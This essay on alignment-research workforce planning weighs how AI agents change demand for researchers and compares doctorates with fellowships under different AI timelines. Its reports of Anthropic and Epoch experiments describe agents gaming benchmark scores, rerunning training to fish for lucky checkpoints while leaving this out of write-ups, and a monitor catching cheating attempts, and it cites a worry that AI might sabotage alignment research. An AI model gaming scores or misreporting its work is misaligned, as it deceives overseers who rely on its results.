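Suppose one person needs eight days to build and run a project's experiments, and two more to check the results and decide what to believe. An employer who wants 100 projects a year needs 1,000 days of work, or five people who each work 200 days. Now suppose AI makes building and running the experiments ten times faster.

| Case | Days on experiments | Days on evaluation | Projects a year | People wanted |
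|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 8 | 2 | 100 | 5 |
| Employer wants no more projects | 0.8 | 2 | 100 | 1.4 |
| Employer wants five times as many | 0.8 | 2 | 500 | 7 |
| The same, and AI speeds up evaluation tenfold | 0.8 | 0.2 | 500 | 2.5 |
| The same, but AI's work takes twice as long to evaluate | 0.8 | 4 | 500 | 12 |

If evaluation still takes two days, the employer will want more people than before once it runs more than about 357 projects a year. It will also want different people, because at 500 projects experiments occupy two people, down from four, and evaluation occupies five, up from one.

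Evaluation also limits the output of the original five people, which rises 3.6 times rather than ten times. Even instant experiments would raise it only fivefold. Thomas Kwa of METR makes the same point about software. If the work other than coding is a strict bottleneck and took half of everyone's time, faster coding can at most double output.

### Two experiments at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI can do alignment research comes from problems where a computer can score the answer. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment, published in April, on training a strong model with answers from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who will have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. The score is the share of the performance gap that the training recovers:

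share recovered = (trained model's score − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's best possible score − weak model's score)

If the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model could reach 80% but gets 70% after training, then training has recovered half of the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work, and recovered 23% of the gap. Anthropic then gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a place to run code, a forum for sharing findings and a server that scored their ideas. After five more days, the agents had recovered 97%. They worked a combined 800 hours, and the computing cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total.

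Anthropic then tried the agents' two best methods, developed on chat tasks, on tasks the agents hadn't seen. The top method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, still twice the human result. The runner-up recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the top method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its real training systems, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only one idea with a simple scoring method, so this result may be weak evidence of what agents could achieve, but it suggests that the agents had found tricks specific to two small models.

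Some agents also gamed the score. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak model and had the strong one choose that answer. Another was supposed to have the model predict whether a piece of code worked, but ran the code instead. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

People still made some important choices. Anthropic picked a problem with a single objective score, and admits that most alignment problems aren't nearly so neat. It also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered less than three times as much as the researchers had. Giving the agents a detailed workflow also hurt their progress.

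In August, Anthropic reported a broader study of ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and privacy violations. Public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) already measure each of these failures. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on small models and kept improving them. They closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. Their best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

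*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, compares AI agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours to devise a method. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, and the human proposals closed 20%. These averages exaggerate the difference, since Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. The people also couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues say the comparison isn't direct.

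Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two sets did about equally well. If that holds more widely, experienced researchers add little by suggesting methods once somebody has written a good test. Human judgement still mattered in writing the test. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, their methods didn't generalise, so the result depended on people having chosen several different ones.

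This time the methods also did well on a large model. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 fix an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts (2.4%), though the monitor was a copy of Opus 4.8. Anthropic didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training. It sells the model it was testing, but it has published the code so that others can check.

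Both projects came out of Anthropic's fellowship, so trainees were automating the kind of experiment that fellows usually run.

### Research without a score

Agents have done much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which two models tried to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published. Neither model had seen the paper on that technique, and each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after allowing for how much it slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

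Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored higher by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. The researchers had to check every result themselves. This is the case in the last row of the table above, where AI's work takes longer to evaluate than a colleague's and employers want more people.

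Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

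The agents understood the questions and proposed approaches much like the authors' own. They then tested these approaches on tiny or artificial datasets and presented the negative results as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their main budget unspent. AI reviewers told them dozens of times that the work wasn't good enough, often for the same reasons the authors later gave, and the agents responded by adding caveats. A junior researcher might make the same mistakes, but a supervisor could correct a junior once and expect them to retain some of the lesson.

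The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher, and there were only two papers. The models are also out of date. Owen and Bye found that GPT-6 Astra scored higher, mostly because it had already learned about the human method, but it still didn't match that method. A later Epoch study, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Judgement therefore still seems to be a weakness, but a planner shouldn't assume that it will remain one for the length of a doctorate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

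### How much faster Anthropic is moving

Tests of single projects can't show how much AI speeds up a whole organisation. METR tried to measure this at Anthropic by examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen staff over eleven weeks. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models.

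The 80% is in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing for their experiments, and that this deserves much of the credit. Tadepalli uses a simple model of progress:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

Labour here includes work by both people and AI. Doubling labour alone raises progress by 46%, and doubling both labour and computing raises it by 100%. After allowing for the extra computing, Tadepalli estimates that AI directly accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

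A workforce planner most needs to know what will limit progress next. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the coming year. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't see whether Anthropic's researchers now spend more of their time checking results. METR's findings also concern work on making models more capable, where progress is easier to score than in much of alignment.

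### What employers expect

The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected to want fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, and to put more weight on research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems. Most of the technical organisations thought that "connectors", who open up new lines of research, would become more valuable within two years as AI took over the daily work of running experiments.

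Senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than juniors do. An experienced engineer can see when the AI's code is badly designed and tell it what to change. Juniors often accept the code as it is, and somebody has to rewrite it later. So AI could widen the gap between juniors and seniors even while it makes both more productive.

One rough estimate of what AI tools are worth to employers comes from an informal poll that Jan Leike of Anthropic mentions in *Alignment is not solved*. Managers of alignment teams would have given up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. A team that does the same work with a quarter fewer people is a third more productive per person, so the poll implies that the tools raised output by at least 11% to 33%. The poll dates from around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and a new one would probably give a higher figure.

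Employers were describing what they expected, so this doesn't mean they have cut junior posts because of AI. They also already had too few senior people to supervise more juniors, so a decline in junior hiring over the next two years could come from either AI or a lack of supervision. It would be worth asking employers which, because more mentors would fix a lack of supervision but wouldn't restore jobs that AI had taken over.

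### Where senior researchers would come from

People usually become good at judging experiments by running them, so an employer who stops hiring juniors may later have nobody to promote. In the earlier example of a field whose mentors increase by 4% a year, halving the number of trainees would eventually stop the growth. The effect wouldn't show for the first four years, because the people who qualify in that time started training before the cut.

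Each employer has a reason to leave training to others, because a competitor can hire a researcher after someone else has paid for their slow early years. AI makes this worse. Juniors used to offset some of the cost of their training by running experiments, and if an agent runs them more cheaply, the employer bears more of that cost. Funders could cover the difference, as they already do with fellowships, though a twelve-week fellowship is a poor substitute for several years in a job.

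Automation might also shorten the training. Research taste is slow to learn because feedback takes months, but if agents can run an experiment overnight, a newcomer could see how dozens of choices turn out in a year. That works only if the newcomer can tell a real result from one an agent got by trying analyses until one looked good, and juniors seem to be bad at this. A sensible first job might be to reproduce agents' results and look for mistakes, with a senior researcher checking a sample. Employers need this work done anyway, and it would teach the skill they expect to be short of.

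### The radiologists who were not replaced

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

American hospitals kept training radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress in 2025 that residency programmes offered a record 1,208 places in radiology that year, 4% more than in 2024, and that vacancy rates had never been higher. Average pay was about $520,000, roughly 48% more than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic employed over 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016, according to the New York Times. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists put the country's shortfall of radiologists at 29% in 2024, although this is the profession's own estimate of need.

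A student who ignored Hinton and entered an American medical school in 2016 would have finished residency in 2025, in time for that job market. Hinton later told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

AI got good at reading many kinds of scan, but a study that Mousa cites found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI had done all of that work and nothing else had changed, hospitals could have managed with about a third fewer radiologists, but they ordered more scans. Many AI products covered only a single condition or performed worse in hospitals they hadn't been trained on, so a radiologist still had to look at the image.

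Alignment research is like radiology in that automating one task doesn't automate the whole job, and cheaper work can lead employers to want more of it, but the comparison is weak in other ways. Doctors need a licence, and regulators and insurers usually insist that a doctor take responsibility for a diagnosis. Nothing similar obliges an AI company to have a person read the results of an alignment experiment. Demand for scans grows as populations age and insurers pay for them, whereas demand for alignment research depends on a handful of companies and funders. The agents in the Anthropic experiments also proposed, ran and analysed their own studies, which is a far larger share of a researcher's job than spotting tumours is of a radiologist's. Finally, people cite radiology because the forecast that AI would replace radiologists failed, so the example can't show how often such forecasts fail.

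Acting too early on a forecast of automation can cause a shortage of trained people. If hospitals had closed their radiology residencies in 2016, they would have saved some money at first and then run short of radiologists, who take nine years to train.

Trainees can also act on a forecast too early. The 2020 forecast of a surplus of emergency physicians in the United States influenced medical trainees' choice of specialty years before the surplus was due. If young alignment researchers decided that AI would soon do their work, a funder could lose much of a cohort whose training it had already paid for, even if employers still wanted to hire them.

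### Hiring fewer people and buying more computing

One argument for spending on computing rather than people is the lower price. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips for its experiments. At $150 an hour, a year of one person's work costs about $300,000, enough to pay for Anthropic's April experiment more than sixteen times. Agents also need no training, so an organisation can add a hundred one month and stop using them the next.

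Speed is the stronger argument for automating alignment research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that if AI does most of the work of making AI more capable, while making it safe still depends on slow and scarce humans, the humans probably won't have enough time. A student who finishes a doctorate in 2032 can't help with that. Leike adds that alignment researchers spend only a small part of their time on decisions about research taste, so automating the engineering would help a great deal even if AI never learned taste. Agents could also try many unpromising ideas and replicate the interesting results until people trusted them.

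Under Tadepalli's equation, an organisation with a fixed budget does best by spending 55% of it on labour and 45% on computing for experiments, however productive the labour becomes. Greater productivity alone therefore doesn't justify having fewer people. Having fewer people makes sense only if agents can do the work people do now, including evaluation.

Carlsmith expects empirical alignment research to be fairly easy to evaluate because it resembles normal science. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate, since often the only test is whether people find the argument convincing after thinking about it. Carlsmith also worries that an AI with goals of its own might sabotage the research. An organisation with few experts would struggle to notice such sabotage.

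More agents may not help with checking. One reader argued in a reply to Leike's essay that science corrects itself because different people make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model tend to make the same ones. Suppose each reviewer misses a subtle flaw 20% of the time. Three people whose mistakes are unrelated will all miss it less than 1% of the time, but three copies of a model that share a blind spot could all miss it 20% of the time. Using models from several developers would help, though less so if their training was similar.

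The argument for buying more computing is convincing where good benchmarks exist and an organisation already has people who can tell whether a result is real. Jobs that consist mainly of tuning methods against a benchmark are a poor choice to train for now. The argument against is stronger for evaluation and conceptual work, where agents fail worst and replacement researchers take longest to train. An employer should buy more computing if its researchers are queuing for chips, but if finished experiments are waiting because nobody has had time to check them, more agents will add to the backlog.

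## What a training place is worth when timelines are uncertain

AI seems least able to replace researchers with good judgement, who also take the longest to train. A doctorate may produce a better researcher than a fellowship, but years later, when AI may already have taken over the work. A funder can estimate how much better the researcher with a doctorate has to be to make up for the delay.

### Expected working years

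Suppose a trainee starts independent research after *T* years and continues until human research stops mattering, either because AI does it better or because it is too late to affect the outcome. Nobody knows when that will be. The simplest assumption is that the end is equally likely to come in any year that it hasn't come already. If *h* is the yearly rate, human research still matters after *t* years with probability e^(−ht). Adding up that probability over all the years after training gives:

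expected working years = (1/h) × e^(−hT)

Here e^(−hT) is the chance of finishing training in time, and 1/h is how long someone who finishes in time can expect to work.

The table uses illustrative figures to compare a six-year doctorate with a six-month fellowship. There is an even chance of the end coming within three and a half years in the fast case (*h* = 0.2) and within fourteen years in the slow case (*h* = 0.05). The last column shows how productive a doctoral graduate must be, as a multiple of a fellowship graduate's productivity, for the two routes to be worth the same.

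| Case | Doctorate | Fellowship | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.5 years | 4.5 years | 3.0 |
| Slow | 14.8 years | 19.5 years | 1.3 |
| Even odds of fast and slow | 8.2 years | 12.0 years | 1.5 |
| Even odds, but a year's work in the fast case counts five times | 11.2 weighted years | 21.1 weighted years | 1.9 |

With even odds, the break-even is much closer to its value in the slow case than in the fast one, because 91% of the doctorate's expected working years come from the slow case. In the first two rows, the break-even depends only on the 5.5-year gap between the routes, so delaying both by a year would not change it.

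But funders pay for every place, including those of trainees who never take a job in the field. If one fellow in five takes a technical post, a fellowship place in the fast case yields 0.9 expected years of work instead of 4.5. If half of doctoral students went into alignment, a doctoral place would yield 0.75 expected years, and the break-even would fall from 3.0 to 1.2. A funder would also have to divide these yields by the cost of each place.

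### Which forecasts fit which case

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The corresponding date for superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, was 2047.

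People often quote the 2050 date without mentioning that it assumes AGI arrives this century. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't moves the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving to about 2057.

Many people who work on AI risk expect powerful AI much sooner. The philosopher Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) gives a median of 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years, for AI that doubles the pace of scientific progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. In August, Ord gave Robert Wiblin the same median but couldn't rule out arrival within nine months. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, had a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, later reported slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

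The best-known forecasts from inside AI companies are earlier still. As Ord recounts, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later he gave 2030 as almost certainly the latest date for something like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Company leaders see unreleased models, but they also use such forecasts to raise money. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of these leaders' warnings.

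The next table turns each median into a constant *h*, counting from December 2026.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median | *h* | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 0.19 | 2.9 |
| Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research | Fully automates AI research and development | March 2031 | 0.16 | 2.4 |
| Ord | Could take over, and doubles the pace of science | 2038 | 0.06 | 1.4 |
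| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI | Fully automates remote work | 2045 | 0.04 | 1.2 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI as defined above, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 0.03 | 1.2 |

None of these milestones is the date when another alignment researcher stops being useful. A company could still want people to check the results after it automates AI research, or it could make its most important decisions before then.

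A single *h* also makes late arrival look too unlikely. Kokotajlo, a leading advocate of short timelines, gives at least a 10% chance that the milestone comes after 2050, whereas the constant rate in the table would make it about 1%. Ord's breakdown of Kokotajlo's forecast puts the chance at 37% that the milestone comes after January 2033, by which time a student who starts a doctorate this autumn would normally have finished. Mixing the fast and slow cases fits this forecast better. With even odds, the median is 2033 and the chance of arrival after 2050 is 15%.

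More expert opinion is unlikely to narrow the range much. Murphy and colleagues found that only about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty. The panel may also be underestimating near-term progress. In the spring, its experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos. This is only one benchmark, and progress outside software could still be slow, but it is a reason not to plan on 2050 alone.

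### Careers that don't fit the formula

Doctoral students do research while they train, and the formula leaves this out. In the fast case, a new student can expect 3.5 years of study and only 1.5 years of work after graduating before human research stops mattering, so most of the research time the funder gets comes during the degree. If trainees on both routes do half as much useful work per year as a fellowship graduate, the break-even falls from 3.0 to 2.0 in the fast case, and from 1.5 to 1.2 with even odds. If they do a tenth as much, it falls only to 2.8 in the fast case. A funder with short timelines should therefore care more about whether the supervisor has a useful project for 2027 than about what the student will know in 2032.

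Attrition has the opposite effect. If 10% of researchers leave the field each year, the doctorate's 14.8 working years in the slow case fall to 4.9, and the fellowship's 19.5 fall to 6.5. The fast case loses proportionately less, because human research would probably have ended before many of the researchers left. The fast case therefore gets more weight in the average, and the break-even with even odds rises from 1.5 to 1.6. If work in the fast case also counts five times as much, the break-even rises from 1.9 to 2.2.

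The formula also treats productivity as fixed, which favours the doctorate. Someone who starts work after a fellowship keeps learning, and may eventually become as productive as a doctoral graduate. Over a long career, the doctorate's advantage therefore depends on how long the graduate's lead lasts. If the lead ends five years after the doctoral student graduates, the break-even rises from 3.0 to 4.2 in the fast case and from 1.3 to 2.4 in the slow one.

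The value of human work also may not end all at once. Employers expect AI to take over running experiments before it takes over judging them. If a doctorate teaches judgement better, its graduates may stay useful for longer. Two extra years of useful work would cut the break-even in the fast case from 3.0 to 2.0. But a fellow who has spent six years working with AI agents might judge their results better than a new doctoral graduate.

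### Is early research worth more than late research?

Counting a year's work in the fast case five times makes a big difference, so it matters whether anything justifies a number like five. In 2014 Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, set out reasons why the same work might be worth more at one time than another. (An existential risk is a threat to humanity's survival or its long-term potential.)

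Ord's main reason to wait was *nearsightedness*. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what will help, so early researchers may work on the wrong problem or on one that others would have solved anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later. Other kinds of work are better done early. Training pays off over the rest of a career, and recruiting people who recruit others can make a movement grow exponentially. Some research has to happen in sequence, so it can't all be left to the last few years.

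By that reasoning, training should come first and most direct research later. But when Ord wrote, a survey of experts had given even odds of human-level AI by 2040, which left about 25 years for training to produce useful research. Ord's own median is now 2038, twelve years away. The argument for training first is now weaker, because a new researcher has less time to do enough work to justify the training, and less reason to fear that present research will be irrelevant.

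A year later Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, put numbers on the opposing considerations. Owen Cotton-Barratt compared work for worlds where AI arrives within 20 years with work for worlds where it arrives in the 50 years after that. Nobody knew how hard the problem was, so Cotton-Barratt assumed that the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work. Under that assumption, each doubling of the work adds the same amount to the chance of success, and one more year of work is worth half as much if others will do twice as much. The comparison then needs three ratios:

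value of work for "soon" ÷ value of work for "later" = (ratio of probabilities) × (ratio of relevance) × (total work if later ÷ total work if soon)

The median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work for the early scenario is about three times as valuable as work for the later one, although the researchers thought the early scenario much less likely.

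Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that today's work attracts more work later. If a funder makes the field 1% larger now, the field stays 1% larger as it grows, so later growth no longer dilutes the contribution. The result depends only on the probabilities and on how much work people have already done on each problem. The median estimates gave a ratio of 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work for the later scenario was about one and a half times as valuable as work for the earlier one. Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

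The inputs were very uncertain. Multiplying all the lowest estimates in the first model gives 0.12, and multiplying all the highest gives 153. The dates have also changed since 2015, when "soon" meant by 2035.

The logarithmic assumption still gives a rough way to choose the weight for the fast case. The median end dates in the fast and slow cases are about ten years apart. If alignment research keeps growing by 25% a year, people will have done about ten times as much of it by the later date, so a year's work would be worth about a tenth as much in the slow case as in the fast one. With even odds, a weight of ten raises the break-even to 2.2. By that standard, five is a moderate choice for someone who only does research, but too high for someone who will also train others, because their trainees add to the growth.

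The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, commissioned a model in 2023 that measures the value of programmes in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year of work done now by a research scientist of average ability on a topic of standard relevance. By default, research in the model loses 20% of its value for each year of delay, because early work in a young subfield can shape it and draw people in. At that rate, a research year today is worth about as much as six research years done eight years from now. If research instead became 20% more valuable each year, because researchers could study more advanced models, a research year today would be worth 0.23 of one done eight years from now.

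The break-even depends more on which of those two rates is used than on whether the forecast is Kokotajlo's or the expert panel's. With the 20% discount, a doctorate must make someone 3.4 times as productive to break even, even if AI never replaces any researchers. If research instead gains 20% in value each year, the break-even in the fast case drops from 3.0 to 1.1.

The Center's model also compared two ways of buying research directly. Five years of a talented doctoral student cost $250,000 and yielded 8.7 quality-adjusted research years, or 35 per million dollars. One year of a talented scientist cost $500,000 and yielded 84, or about 170 per million. This isn't a fair test of a doctorate as training, because the model excluded any research done after the funding stopped and valued a student's labour at a tenth of a scientist's. Research stipends for undergraduates yielded more than either,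 at 340 per million, because they were cheap and were assumed to lead some students to more relevant topics. That figure already allows for discounting, people leaving and changes in productivity, which together cut the stipends' estimated benefit from 900 research years to 17.

Most of the model's inputs were first-pass guesses, and switching from one plausible view of which topics are relevant to another could change a programme's result a thousandfold. The model is more useful for finding out which guesses matter than for ranking programmes.

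Funders also have to decide how fast to spend. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a single funder who divides money between research and influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Leaving out influence, the two main equations are:

change in money per year = interest − spending

change in research per year = spending^0.3 − 3% of existing research

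The exponent of 0.3 means that doubling the spending in a year produces only 23% more research. The 3% is the share of research that goes out of date. Cook and Corlouer then looked for the spending schedule that gave the best chance of a good outcome, averaged over the dates when AGI might arrive.

In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend between 5% and 35% of their money each year, compared with at most 3% at the time. If alignment is hard, the figure was 35% for a median timeline of 2030 and about 5% for a median of 2050. Their model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook reports spending at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". In the model, money grows until the funder spends it. They counted Sam Bankman-Fried's $17 billion among the available funds, and FTX went bankrupt the month after they published.

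For training decisions, the bigger problem is the assumption that money becomes research immediately. A funder who wants more doctoral graduates in 2035 has to pay for places by 2029. Adding this training lag would move some spending earlier if timelines are long. With short timelines, it would limit what the 35% could buy, because the funder could hire only the few people who were already trained or nearly so.

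Cook and Corlouer's model also differs from Cotton-Barratt's on whether an extra year of research is worth more when the field has done less. In their model, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so extra work helps little when the field is badly unprepared, a lot in the middle, and little again near the top. If AI arrives early, while the field is still at the bottom of the curve, a year's work could be worth less than if AI arrives later. Cook and Corlouer found that this only occasionally justified saving money for later when timelines were short. The conditions included a low current chance of success, a realistic prospect of reaching the steep part of the curve within a few decades, and a low discount rate.

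### Short timelines, long timelines or both

The essay *Timelines to what?*, on Coefficient Giving's blog, illustrates the argument for short timelines with a two-year master's degree in public policy that starts in January 2027. The degree makes someone 40% more effective until 2036 and makes no difference after that. If AI transforms the world at the end of 2033, the student gets the same amount done in five years at 140% effectiveness as in seven ordinary years without the degree.

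The essay then replaces the single date with Greenblatt's estimate of when people will make the most important decisions about AI: 15% of their importance falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. The student gives up the 15 points before 2029 and gains 40% of the 45 points in 2029–2036, or 18, so the degree comes out slightly ahead. Finally, the essay triples the weight of work before 2029 and cuts the weight of work after 2036 to a third, because fewer people work on the problem now and it is easier to see which companies and methods matter. After rescaling to 100, the student gives up 44 points to gain 17, so the degree is much worse than starting work now.

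A doctorate that runs from January 2027 to the end of 2032 misses much more. On Greenblatt's figures, it misses 40% of the importance and a six-month fellowship misses about 4%, so the break-even is 1.6. With the extra weighting, the doctorate misses 68% and the fellowship 11%, which raises the break-even to 2.8. The essay's weights come from an internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and by the essay's own account they may be completely wrong.

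Greenblatt also argues that work aimed at short timelines stays useful if AI takes longer, while people working on distant scenarios have to guess what AI will look like. This is partly true of training. A fellow who starts work in 2027 can still take a doctorate in 2030, though changing course takes time and some people never return to study.

Ord thinks people who work on AI risk may already do too little work that takes five years or more to produce results, such as doctorates and training promising students. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If someone's best option took five to ten years to produce results, Ord guesses it would still be their best about half the time after allowing for timelines. Ord accepts that direct work counts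 for more while the field is small, which can matter more than the chance of finishing too late.

Adam Gleave, in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, argues that the alternatives to a doctorate are usually much worse at producing research leads. Gleave doesn't recommend a doctorate for most roles, and advises people who want to become strong empirical contributors to join a good team as research engineers. If Gleave is right, a doctorate is most likely to break even in the roles where employers report the worst shortages. But *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* points out that short timelines probably mean that something like current methods will lead to AGI, and that the most advanced models are harder to study at a university than in a company. If so, under short timelines a doctorate would teach less of what matters as well as finish too late.

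Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, advises people who can already do useful work on preventing an AI takeover to focus on scenarios in which AI automates its own development by about 2027. It advises funders to focus on scenarios in which this happens closer to 2035, because organisations can't absorb tens of billions of dollars, or train enough researchers to use it, in a year or two. Donors can, however, pay to train researchers in time for 2035.

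Taylor and MacAskill also estimate that the future would be worth 30% to 50% more if AI arrived around 2035 than in 2027, assuming that humanity avoids a takeover. They had expected an even later arrival to be better, but changed their minds after considering that China would then have more influence. They warn that they could easily have favoured 2027 if they had done the same exercise on another day, so a funder shouldn't rely on this estimate. The argument about how fast organisations can absorb money doesn't depend on it.

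In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney suggests that staff at leading AI companies and in important government posts should concentrate on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all believe the same forecast. This reasoning applies well to training, because an engineer who could join a company team within months gives up much more by starting a doctorate than a school-leaver who has nothing to contribute yet. A funder who controls only part of the money should also look at what other funders support. If they are all paying for twelve-week programmes, another doctoral place may be worth more than the formula suggests.

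These views differ less over dates than over how much a year of research is worth if AI arrives early. The formula multiplies the odds of the fast case by the extra weight on its years. Someone who thinks the fast case is five times as likely as the slow one and weights every year equally therefore gets the same break-even, 1.9, as someone who gives the two cases even odds and weights years in the fast case five times as heavily. Greenblatt puts extra weight on the early years because few people are working on the problem. Ord accepts part of that, but thinks investments in people and organisations can grow enough over a decade to outweigh it.

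If the fast and slow cases are equally likely, a doctorate that doubles a researcher's productivity is the better choice unless a year's work in the fast case counts more than 6.7 times as much as a year's work in the slow case. If the doctorate raises productivity by only half, that threshold falls to 1.2, so almost any preference for early work makes the doctorate the worse choice. None of the models includes a measurement of how much a doctorate raises productivity. Most research leads have a doctorate, but universities admit people who were already promising, so this alone can't show whether a doctorate multiplies productivity by closer to 1.5 or 2.

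## Planning rules that tolerate forecast error

A funder who has chosen between doctorates and fellowships has to choose again a year later, while most of the people already paid for are still in training. The funder can easily forget to count these trainees. Suppose the funder wants 1,000 alignment researchers, the field has 600, and training takes three years. If the funder counts only current researchers, it sees a gap of 400 each January and starts 400 trainees. The gap closes only when the first group finishes, and by then two more groups of 400 are in training.

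| January of year | Researchers | In training | New trainees | Researchers (pipeline counted) | In training (pipeline counted) | New trainees (pipeline counted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 0 | 400 | 600 | 0 | 400 |
| 2 | 600 | 400 | 400 | 600 | 400 | 0 |
| 3 | 600 | 800 | 400 | 600 | 400 | 0 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 800 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1,400 | 400 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1,800 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

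The first funder ends with 1,800 researchers, and a funder who counts the people in training ends with 1,000, even though both perfectly forecast how many researchers they wanted. The overshoot grows with the training lag. If training took six years, the first funder would end with 3,000, and if it took one year, there would be no overshoot.

A real planner must also allow for people who leave and trainees who never take a post:

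new trainees = (target − present researchers who will still be there − current trainees who will take posts) ÷ share of new trainees who take posts

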